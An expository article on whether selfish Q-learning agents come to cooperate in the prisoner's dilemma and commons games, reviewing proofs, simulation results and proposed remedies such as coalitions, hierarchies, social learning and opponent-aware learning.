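# Selfish learning agents and the tragedy of the commons: whether coalitions, hierarchies and social learning produce cooperation

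## The prisoner's dilemma, the commons and learning agents

A selfish learning agent is a person, an animal or a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise only its own payoff. When several such agents share a fishery, a road or a market, each may learn habits that leave all of them worse off than if all had held back. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The smallest example, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players with two actions each. In the tragedy of the commons, many players draw on a shared resource and deplete it through overuse. Researchers have proposed coalitions, hierarchies and social learning as solutions to both, and judging those proposals requires attention to what the players gain, what they can do and how they learn.

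### Two players, one round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess and incriminate the other. Silence helps the other suspect, so it counts as cooperating. Confessing is defecting. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

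| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the "temptation"), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the "reward"), P = 1 for mutual defection (the "punishment") and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker's payoff").

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player does not need to predict the other's choice or know the other's payoffs. Both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

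The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma meet two conditions. The first is T > R > P > S. Defection is the better reply to either move because T > R and P > S, and mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation because R > P. The second condition, 2R > T + S, matters when the same players meet repeatedly. With the standard numbers, two players who take turns exploiting each other each average 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they get by always cooperating. If T were 7, they would each average 3.5 by taking turns, which is more than they get by always cooperating.

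The outer inequalities also correspond to two separate motives, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Some social dilemmas contain only one of them. In Stag Hunt, a player defects only out of fear that the other will, so a credible promise to cooperate solves the problem. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives. Reassurance does not help much there, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains 2 by defecting.

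A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the one-round game. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, while a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection rises from 3 to 5. Both players would do better if they switched from defection to cooperation together, since each would get 3 instead of 1. An equilibrium can be bad for every player because the definition only rules out gains from one player changing alone.

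### What repetition changes

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, so defecting in one round may lower a player's payoff in later ones.

If both players know exactly how many rounds there will be, the threat of punishment should, in theory, fail. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in the next-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. But in long games of known length, people cooperate about as much as in games with no fixed end, except in the final few rounds. Flood and Dresher had already seen something similar in 1950, when they had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on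 a draft of their report that human players could not be expected to reason back through a hundred moves.

Most later work therefore assumes that after each round the game continues with some fixed probability *p*. The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worse than always cooperating if *p* exceeds 1/2. A player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating while the other player retaliates, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This beats steady cooperation unless *p* is at least 2/3, which corresponds to an average of three or more rounds. Above that threshold, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate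 throughout.

Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but not certain, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A set of results called the folk theorem shows that, when players care enough about the future, there are equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation from none to all. The agents' behavior also depends heavily on how they arrive at their strategies, so knowing that they are selfish and meet repeatedly is not enough to predict it.

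Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, but its reputation has since declined. In a tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, under close to the original rules, it finished fourteenth of fifty. It also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident ends the cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even a small error rate in a long game reduces their average payoff to the mean of the four payoffs, 2.25 here, the same as if both chose their moves at random. This weakness matters for learning agents because they deliberately try actions other than the one they currently rate best.

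### From two players to a commons

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science*. The article mainly argued for restricting people's freedom to have children, but it is best remembered for a scenario Hardin took from the nineteenth-century economist William Foster Lloyd. Several herdsmen graze cattle on a pasture open to all. Suppose one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 16 worth of damage to the grass, shared equally among four herdsmen. The owner bears only 4 of the damage and is 6 better off, while the village is 6 worse off. Each herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". However, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented in the field that real communities have often done better under rules they made themselves.

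Experimenters usually study the many-player problem with a simpler model, the public goods game. Four players hold 10 units each, and each decides whether to put the 10 into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, including any who did not contribute. If all contribute, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If only one player defects, that player keeps 10 and receives a quarter of 48, for a total of 22. If only one contributes, that player gets back a quarter of 16, which is 4.

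| Others who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

Keeping the money pays 6 more in every row, because each unit put into the pot creates 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. More generally, the game is a social dilemma when the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, as *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* sets out. Below 1, the group loses money by contributing, and above the number of players, even a selfish player gains by contributing. Experiments with people often use this game with the stakes doubled. In *Conducting interactive experiments online*, for example, groups of four played ten rounds with 20 points each and the same multiplier of 1.6.

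Players contribute to a public good but take from a commons, a distinction *Dilemma of Dilemmas* makes explicitly. One can often translate between the two by treating restraint as a contribution. But if cooperating means keeping one's only cow off the pasture, universal cooperation leaves good grass uneaten, and the village does best when some cows graze. The temptation to defect stays at 6 in the table however many others contribute, while on the pasture it grows as others hold back, because their restraint leaves better grass for anyone who doesn't. A simulation of a commons can therefore mislead if it reports only how often agents cooperate. The total harvest over time is a better measure of success.

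### What the small games leave out

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma adds memory but leaves the payoff matrix the same in every round. A real commons has a stock that shrinks with use and regrows. For example, a full bay might hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season might grow by a quarter, up to that limit. If four boats land 5 tonnes each, the remaining 80 tonnes grow back to 100, and the boats can keep doing so indefinitely. If they land 15 tonnes each, the remaining 40 tonnes grow to only 50, and the boats catch all of it the next season. Each greedy boat has then landed 27.5 tonnes, a total that each restrained boat passes in its sixth season.

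A single payoff matrix can't describe this bay, because the payoff from a catch of 15 tonnes depends on how much everyone caught in earlier years. Retaliation also works less well than in the repeated game. Fishers who respond to overfishing by overfishing themselves speed up the collapse, and returning to cooperation has no benefit once the fish are gone.

The other omission is that users of a commons choose among many degrees of use. If each boat lands 6 tonnes instead of 5, the stock falls from 100 to 95 and then to about 89 over two seasons. A crew that tries the larger catch gets more fish today and a slight decline later, and the other crews bear most of that decline. This makes it much harder to learn that 6 tonnes is too much than to learn that 15 is. Some models of learning remove this difficulty by allowing only the two extremes. In *Learning in public goods games*, for instance,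 players contribute everything or nothing.

Leibo and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, raised both points against the standard matrix games and added others. In a real dilemma, a player can often see what another is starting to do and react before the action is complete, and players usually have only partial information about the resource and each other. On this view, cooperativeness is a matter of degree and describes a pattern of behaviour over time rather than a single move. Results from the two-action game may still apply to a fishery, but researchers need to show that they do.

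### How a selfish agent learns

Q-learning is a standard rule for learning by trial and error, and it recurs throughout research on this question. The agent keeps a table with one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The number estimates the long-run payoff of taking that action there and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each move the agent corrects one entry:

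$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here *r* is the payoff the agent has received and *s′* is its new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. The last term is the estimate for the best action available in the new situation.

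For example, an agent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma might remember the previous round and learn with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Both players have just cooperated, and the agent's estimate for defecting in that situation is 20. It defects, the other player cooperates, and it receives 5. It is now in the situation "I defected, the other cooperated", where its best estimate is only 12, perhaps because the other player retaliated after earlier defections of this kind. The experience is worth 5 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, and the new estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 15.8 = 19.16. The estimate for defecting has fallen slightly, even though the agent has just received the highest payoff in the game. This is how a purely selfish learner could come to cooperate. An agent with no memory cannot learn to cooperate this way, because it has only one situation and its present move cannot change where it will be next.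 For that agent, the rule reduces to a running average of the payoffs from each action.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. If its first defection earned a reward of 1 while its estimate for cooperating was still 0, it would defect forever without trying cooperation. Learners therefore explore. The simplest method is to pick the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Another method, Boltzmann exploration, makes an action more likely the higher its estimate, so an action that looks nearly as good as the best is tried much more often than one that looks terrible. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) describe both methods in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* and show that the choice between them can affect whether cooperation appears.

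Q-learning provably finds the best strategy if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, reduces its learning rate in a suitable way and faces an environment whose rules stay fixed. A second learner breaks the last condition because it is part of the first agent's environment and changes its behaviour as it learns. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for dealing with this problem.

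The payoffs above show how this goes wrong. Against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns an average of 2.7 a round and defecting earns 4.6. If the partner then learns to defect and cooperates only 10% of the time, cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting 1.4. An agent that has been defecting throughout will lower its estimate for defection towards 1.4, but it has hardly tried cooperating lately, so its estimate for cooperation may still be near 2.7. Cooperation now looks like the better action because its estimate dates from when the partner usually cooperated. Exploration adds to the problem because each agent's random trials look to the other like a change in strategy, much as accidental defections do to tit-for-tat.

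Waltman and Kaymak dispute the argument that two learning agents must end up at a Nash equilibrium, which for agents without memory means mutual defection. The argument assumes that both agents eventually stop changing. Each would then face a fixed environment and would have learned the best reply to the other, and a pair of best replies is a Nash equilibrium. Proofs about simple learners show that they need not stop changing in this way.

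### Three remedies, and three things a remedy can change

A coalition is a group that agents can join or leave and whose members must treat one another in an agreed way. In a hierarchy, some agents direct, advise, rank above or sanction others. Social learning means changing behaviour by copying others, usually the more successful, instead of relying on one's own trial and error. These terms describe how a society of agents is organised, but they don't explain why cooperation rises when it does. To explain that, it helps to ask whether the arrangement changed the payoffs, the available actions or the way the agents learn.

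The most direct way to produce cooperation is to change the payoffs. If every defection carries a fine of 2.5, a defector gets 2.5 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of 1 against another defector. Cooperation is then the better reply to either move. Selfish learners who cooperate under such a fine are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation doesn't show that they can overcome one. Somebody also has to detect defectors and collect the fines. If doing so lowers an agent's own payoff, each agent would rather leave it to the others, which creates a second social dilemma unless the designer of the simulation supplies the enforcement.

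A different approach is to restrict the agents' actions. In the simulation that Weerakoon (2015) describes in *Coalition Formation for Simulating and Analyzing Iterative Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent can pay a leader a one-time fee to join a coalition, and members always cooperate with one another. Because the program imposes this cooperation, agents learn only whether to join, whether to stay and how to treat outsiders, and evidence for the coalition has to come from those choices. Letting agents pick their partners roughly fits this approach too, because a defector cannot exploit anyone if nobody will play with it.

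The remaining approach is to change how agents learn while leaving payoffs and actions the same. Agents might remember more, or try to predict how the other player will respond. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses prediction and deliberately rules out both partner choice and changes to the rewards. Cooperation under these conditions is the strongest evidence that learners can solve a social dilemma on their own, though it may still depend on every agent using the new learning rule. If an agent would earn more with the old rule, switching back would be another form of defection.

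Social learning usually belongs in this last category, and its effect is hard to predict, as the public goods game shows. In a group of three contributors and one defector, the defector earns 22 and each contributor earns 12, so agents who copy the top earner in their own group will spread defection. But a group in which everyone contributes earns 16 per member, compared with 10 in a group where nobody does, so agents who copy the more successful group will spread cooperation.

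Many proposed institutions change more than one thing at once. A leader who taxes members and dictates their moves changes both their payoffs and their actions. A hierarchy may fine its members, command them or only advise them. If a simulation adds a coalition, a tax and a new learning rule together and cooperation rises, researchers can tell which was responsible only by removing them one by one in further runs.

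## Do selfish learners always end in defection? Proofs and two-player experiments

Proposals for coalitions, hierarchies and other institutions usually rest on the premise that selfish learners end in mutual defection. Where that premise is false, researchers may credit an institution with cooperation that the learners would have reached without it. Two-player games are the best place to test the premise, because they are simple enough for proofs and take little computation to simulate for millions of rounds. Whether the learners end in defection depends on the payoffs, on whether they remember the previous round and on how they explore.

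### The argument from settled learning

The premise that selfish learners always end in defection rests on the argument that two learners that have settled must be in a Nash equilibrium, which without memory means mutual defection. Waltman and Kaymak dispute this argument, though early experiments fitted it. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), the Q-learners without memory always learned to defect, according to Waltman and Kaymak. But Waltman and Kaymak had simulated firms that used Q-learning to decide how much to produce, and those firms learned to cooperate to some extent, which should not have happened if the argument were sound.

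One weak point is that an agent's behaviour can settle while its estimates are out of date. The agent may keep cooperating only because, when it last defected, the other player defected too. The other weak point is the final step, which fails once agents remember even one round, because the game can then also have cooperative equilibria.

### Learners without memory

Waltman and Kaymak proved what happens to two memoryless Q-learners when the learning rate is 1 and exploration is extremely rare but never stops. With a learning rate of 1, an agent's estimate for an action is the last payoff that action earned.

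Suppose such a pair plays with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both agents are cooperating, and each last defected when the other was defecting too. Both therefore estimate 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so they keep cooperating. Then agent A tries defecting, and A receives 5 while B receives 0. In the next round both defect, A because 5 beats 3 and B because 1 beats 0, and each receives 1. A's estimates are now back to 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so A cooperates again. B still estimates 0 for cooperating, so B defects and A receives 0. Both agents now value cooperating at 0, less than defecting, so they defect from then on and each receives 1 per round.

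A single experiment has ended cooperation, but restoring it requires both agents to try cooperating in the same round, because an agent that cooperates alone receives 0 again. After they do, each estimates a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

This argument does prove that defection wins for ε-greedy agents, which experiment at the same rate whatever their estimates are. If ε is the chance of picking an action at random, cooperation breaks down with probability about ε per round and returns with probability ε²/4. As ε shrinks, the pair spends nearly all its time defecting, whatever the payoffs.

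Boltzmann exploration changes the result because agents then experiment less when the alternative looks much worse. The chance of an experiment is roughly exp(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the two estimates and τ is a "temperature" that sets how much the agent explores. During mutual cooperation the gap is R − P. During mutual defection it is P − S, but two experiments have to coincide, so the relevant probability is exp(−2(P − S)/τ). When τ is very small, the pair therefore cooperates almost all the time if

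$$R-P > 2(P-S)$$

and defects almost all the time if the inequality runs the other way. With the standard payoffs both sides equal 2, an exact tie. Either player can end cooperation by experimenting alone, while there is only one way to restore it, so in a tie the pair cooperates a third of the time.

Waltman and Kaymak then tested how much the results depend on the assumptions. For each setting, they ran 50 games of 500,000 rounds, gradually reduced exploration, and counted the games in which both agents were cooperating at the end.

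| T, R, P, S | R − P | 2(P − S) | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | Boltzmann, α = 1 | ε-greedy, α = 0.05 | ε-greedy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 49 | 13 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 1, the results follow the theorem closely. In the third row, which doubles every payoff of the standard game, cooperation survived in at most 10 of 50 games, and in none at the more usual learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2. A researcher who tried only those payoffs would have concluded that memoryless learners always defect, while one who tried only the first row's would have concluded nearly the opposite.

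In the first row of the table, ε-greedy agents never cooperated with a learning rate of 1 but, surprisingly, cooperated in 48 of 50 games with a learning rate of 0.05. The proof for ε-greedy agents doesn't cover such slow learners.

### How the errors of two learners synchronise

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain how slow ε-greedy learners without memory can cooperate. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 2 dollars and can put them into a pool, which grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With *g* = 1.8, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8.

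While both agents cooperate, each occasionally experiments with defecting and earns 3.8. Their estimates for defecting gradually rise until one agent's exceeds its estimate for cooperating, and that agent starts to defect regularly. The other agent soon follows, since cooperating now earns it only 1.8. Both then defect in almost every round and earn 2, so their estimates for defecting drop quickly. Their estimates for cooperating barely move, because they hardly ever cooperate. These estimates still reflect the period when both cooperated, so cooperating soon looks better again to both agents.

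Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each payoff depends on both agents' actions. The result looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness, although neither agent can remember what the other did.

To analyse the cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the jumpy learning process with a smooth approximation and assumed that both agents start with the same estimates. They proved that the agents always end in defection if the exploration rate is at least

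$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

Below that exploration rate, the agents' starting estimates determine whether they defect steadily or switch back and forth, preferring cooperation at least half of the time. For *g* = 1.8, the threshold is 2/3. At an exploration rate of 0.1, the formula gives cooperation as the preferred action about 99% of the time. For *g* = 1.1, the threshold is just under 0.1, so agents with the same exploration rate would defect. Simulations showed the same pattern, with defection only at low values of *g*. In this family of games, T + S always equals R + P. The standard payoffs do not meet this condition, so the threshold does not apply to them.

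This kind of cooperation depends on the agents being bad at learning. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that agents learn to defect instead when they update their estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example because they find out after each round what the other action would have earned. An ordinary defector could also exploit the cooperative phases until its partner's estimates caught up. Spontaneous coupling shows that selfish learners don't always defect, but it is little help in making cooperation last among agents that keep improving.

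### One round of memory and three equilibria

An agent that remembers the previous round can respond differently to each of its four possible outcomes, which gives it 16 possible strategies. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work showing that only three of these strategies can be an equilibrium for Q-learners when both players use the same one.

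| Strategy | After both defected | After both cooperated | After one defected | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | always |
| Grim trigger | defect | cooperate | defect | if γ is high enough |
| Pavlov | cooperate | cooperate | defect | if γ is high enough |
| Lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | never |

Tit-for-tat is not among the equilibria, although two tit-for-tat players can be in a Nash equilibrium from the first round. The equilibrium used here is stricter because the strategy must be the best choice in every situation, including those that arise only by accident. A tit-for-tat player who has just seen me cooperate will cooperate next, whatever that player did in the last round. My best reply should therefore be the same whether we both cooperated or I was exploited. Tit-for-tat prescribes cooperating in the first case and defecting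 in the second, and both can be best replies only if the two actions are worth exactly the same.

Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever the players made the same move in the previous round. To see when it is an equilibrium, suppose both players use it and both have just cooperated. A player who cooperates again gets R now and R in the next round. A player who defects gets T now. Their moves then differ, so both defect in the next round and get P, after which both return to cooperating. Only two rounds differ between the two paths, and cooperating is better if

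$$R+\gamma R > T+\gamma P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

Under grim trigger, one defection leads to permanent mutual defection. Cooperating is better if R/(1 − γ) exceeds T + γP/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ > (T − R)/(T − P). The longer punishment makes this condition easier to satisfy.

The standard payoffs do badly on these tests compared with two other games. The first is the standard game with R raised from 3 to 4, and the second is the pool game with *g* = 1.8.

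| | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless Boltzmann learners | exact tie | cooperate | cooperate |
| Grim trigger needs | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.25 | γ > 0.11 |
| Pavlov needs | γ > 1 (impossible) | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.125 |

However patient the players are, their discount factor γ is below 1, so Pavlov can never be an equilibrium in the standard game. Grim trigger can be an equilibrium, but it is of little use to learners that explore. One random defection sets off mutual defection, which ends only when both players try cooperating in the same round.

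Studies that use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 therefore test learners under unusually hard conditions. Memory-one agents that defect in such a study might have cooperated with R = 4. A coalition or hierarchy that raises cooperation in this game also starts from a low baseline, so researchers should try other payoffs before crediting it with solving a problem that learners in general cannot solve.

A longer memory would relax the constraint. If players punish a defection with two rounds of mutual defection before returning to cooperation, the gain of 2 from defecting must be smaller than the discounted loss of 2 in each punishment round. This requires γ + γ² > 1, or γ above about 0.62. The longer memory is necessary because an agent that remembers only the last round cannot distinguish the first round of punishment from the second.

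### From defection to Pavlov, step by step

Learners may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, especially if they begin by defecting, but Bertrand and colleagues proved that they can. Their agents learn by self-play, with both players sharing a single table of estimates. In the simplest case, the agents don't explore, so they always choose the action with the higher estimate.

The experiments used the pool game with *g* = 1.8 and γ = 0.6. In that game permanent mutual defection is worth 2/0.4 = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9. Suppose the table starts like this, with defection also preferred after one-sided rounds:

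| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 7 |
| Both cooperated | 8 | 8.5 |

Defecting has the higher estimate everywhere, so both agents defect. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate of 7 towards its true value of 5 and leaves the other estimates unchanged. Once that estimate drops below 6, the agents prefer to cooperate after mutual defection.

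The agents now follow lose-shift. They cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so the game alternates between the two. As they alternate, their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, the long-run value of alternating. When it drops below 8, they begin to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, which makes their strategy Pavlov.

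From there both agents cooperate in every round. Their estimate for cooperating rises from 8 to 9 while their estimate for defecting stays just under 8, so neither has a reason to change again. The number of rounds in each phase is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

The proof requires the estimates in the agents' starting table to be optimistic, but only within limits. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection has to begin above 5, or the agents never stop defecting. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation has to begin between 6.5 and 9. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions in simulation, the agents did not reach Pavlov. A programmer can set these values directly in a small table but not in a neural network, so Bertrand and colleagues suggest approximating them by first training the agent on random play.

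A second theorem extends the result to agents that explore, showing that they reach a "cooperative policy" with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are both small enough. This definition of cooperative includes lose-shift, although two lose-shift players defect in every other round. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was common when both parameters were small, but it never appeared at an exploration rate of 0.2. A small neural network was trained first against a random opponent and then against itself. It also moved from always defecting to Pavlov, after about 6,000 training steps.

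The shared table is the most serious limitation, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge. It makes both agents switch to cooperation in the same round. With separate tables, one agent would usually switch first, receive 1.8 instead of 3.6 and lower its estimate for cooperating. The theorem therefore assumes away much of the coordination problem that makes the game hard for two independent learners. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, though they kept switching strategies instead of settling on Pavlov.

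### When exploration never stops

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) gave each agent its own table and kept the learning and exploration rates constant, so the agents never settle on a strategy. They proved that, if the learning rate is low enough, the pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy the other agent could play. Because there is no final outcome, Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much of the time the agents cooperate.

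Their prediction rests on how easily noise can dislodge a pair from an equilibrium. A strategy changes when random fluctuations reverse the order of two estimates, which is easiest where the estimates are closest. If both agents always defect, the gap is P − S in every situation. If both play Pavlov, the smallest gap is the advantage of cooperating after mutual cooperation, R + γR − T − γP. With very little exploration, Pavlov is therefore harder to dislodge than mutual defection when

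$$\gamma(R-P) > (T-R)+(P-S)$$

This is the Pavlov condition with P − S added on the right, so cooperation can be an equilibrium without dominating. For the standard payoffs, γ would have to exceed 1.5, which is further out of reach than before. With R = 4, it would have to exceed 0.67. Exploration makes the condition harder to meet. If the agents act at random 10% of the time, the full formula raises the threshold for R = 4 from 0.67 to about 0.85.

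Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, running each from ten different starting tables for 200 million rounds. They scored it with the F1 measure, which combines the share of predicted cases that were right with the share of actual cases that the formula predicted. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, where a perfect rule scores 1 and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

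Those scores depend on a generous definition of cooperation. The formula scored best, about 0.95, when predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 when predicting whether both agents would cooperate in most rounds. Near the boundary, on its cooperative side, one agent exploited the other in many rounds, and the two shared these roles about equally. Even a steady Pavlov pair defects now and then, because each accident leads to a round of mutual defection. The formula therefore shows where defection stops being the normal outcome, not where full cooperation begins.

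The simulations also help interpret the proof about self-play. When learning and exploration were slow, even 200 million rounds were not always enough for the ten starting tables to lead to the same behaviour. Over any shorter period, starting values can determine whether two agents cooperate, as they do in Bertrand and colleagues' work.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a similar frontier with exploration rates held constant between 0.01 and 0.1. Schaefer counted a pair of strategies as cooperative only if it restored cooperation after mutual defection and never left one player permanently exploited. The frontier was in the same place whether the starting values were optimistic or pessimistic. However, the frontier is an empirical regularity, and Schaefer estimated its correction factor from the simulations.

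### Learners against tit-for-tat and against each other

Most of these results concern two copies of the same learner. Sandholm and Crites also paired Q-learners with a fixed tit-for-tat player, and all of them learned to play optimally against it. The Q-learning guarantee covers this case because a fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round is a stable environment for an agent that remembers that round. With the standard payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is steady cooperation if γ is above 2/3, so a selfish learner can learn to cooperate with a partner that reliably retaliates and forgives.

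Against another Q-learner, all the agents struggled. Sandholm and Crites give two reasons. The opponent kept changing as it learned, and unlike tit-for-tat it had no built-in policy that encouraged cooperation. How well a pair did depended on its design:

- **Length of history.** Agents that saw more past rounds did better.
- **Type of memory.** Agents with lookup tables did better than agents with recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.
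- **Exploration.** Agents that kept exploring for longer did better.

The advantage of longer histories fits the calculation above, in which two rounds of punishment can sustain cooperation where one round cannot. The advantage of tables over networks suggests that more powerful learners do not necessarily cooperate more. Unlike a table, which has its categories from the start, a network has to learn what to remember while its opponent is also changing.

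In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) changed the rewards that agents learn from. The game's payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3, but some of the Q-learners converted these internally into 3.81, 1.76, −44.82 and −46.32, values that an evolutionary search had selected because they led to mutual cooperation. They found that the conversion increased cooperation, even though the converted game is still a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

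The conditions above suggest why. Pavlov is an equilibrium for γ above 0.17 with the actual payoffs, and for γ above 0.04 with the converted ones. Under the converted payoffs, mutual defection is so bad that the temptation to defect hardly matters. But these agents no longer learn from their own payoffs. Someone has chosen their motives to encourage cooperation, so their success is little evidence of how selfish learners behave without such intervention.

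### Learners that anticipate the other's learning

Standard Q-learners mistakenly treat the other player as part of a fixed environment, which causes many of their difficulties. In a doctoral dissertation on repeated games, Crandall argued that this is why traditional reinforcement learners pick up short-sighted strategies, and he developed alternatives that look further ahead. In later research, agents calculate how their own behaviour will change what the other player learns.

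The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. An ordinary learner looks for a small change in its strategy that would raise its payoff if the other player's strategy stayed the same, while a LOLA agent looks for one that would raise its payoff after the other player's next learning step. This gives retaliation an extra benefit, because punishing a defection makes defecting less profitable for the other player, who then learns to do it less often. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents tend to learn something close to tit-for-tat in settings where ordinary learners of the same type end up defecting.

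The original LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. COLA (2022) makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. LOQA (2024) assumes only that the opponent favours actions with high Q-values. It doesn't simulate the opponent's learning step, so it needs much less computation.

However, anticipation does not make an agent cooperative. M-FOS, a 2022 method that learns to shape its opponent over many games, found a way to extort ordinary learners by steering them into cooperating while it kept the larger share. Two agents that anticipate each other may reach a fair bargain, but an agent that meets a simpler learner can often gain more by exploiting it.

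### Is the cooperation an artefact?

Many simulations, particularly of pricing algorithms, reduce exploration to zero so that behaviour settles down. Meylahn and Schäfer describe an objection by the economists Abada and Lambin, who identified this fading exploration as a key driver of the cooperation in such studies. If two agents happen to be cooperating when exploration runs out, neither will ever discover that defecting would earn a higher payoff. On this view, what looks like a system of rewards and punishments may be left over from a learning process that stopped too soon.

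Cooperation does not require exploration to fade. Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration going, as did Schaefer, and in both cases cooperation still dominated for suitable payoffs.

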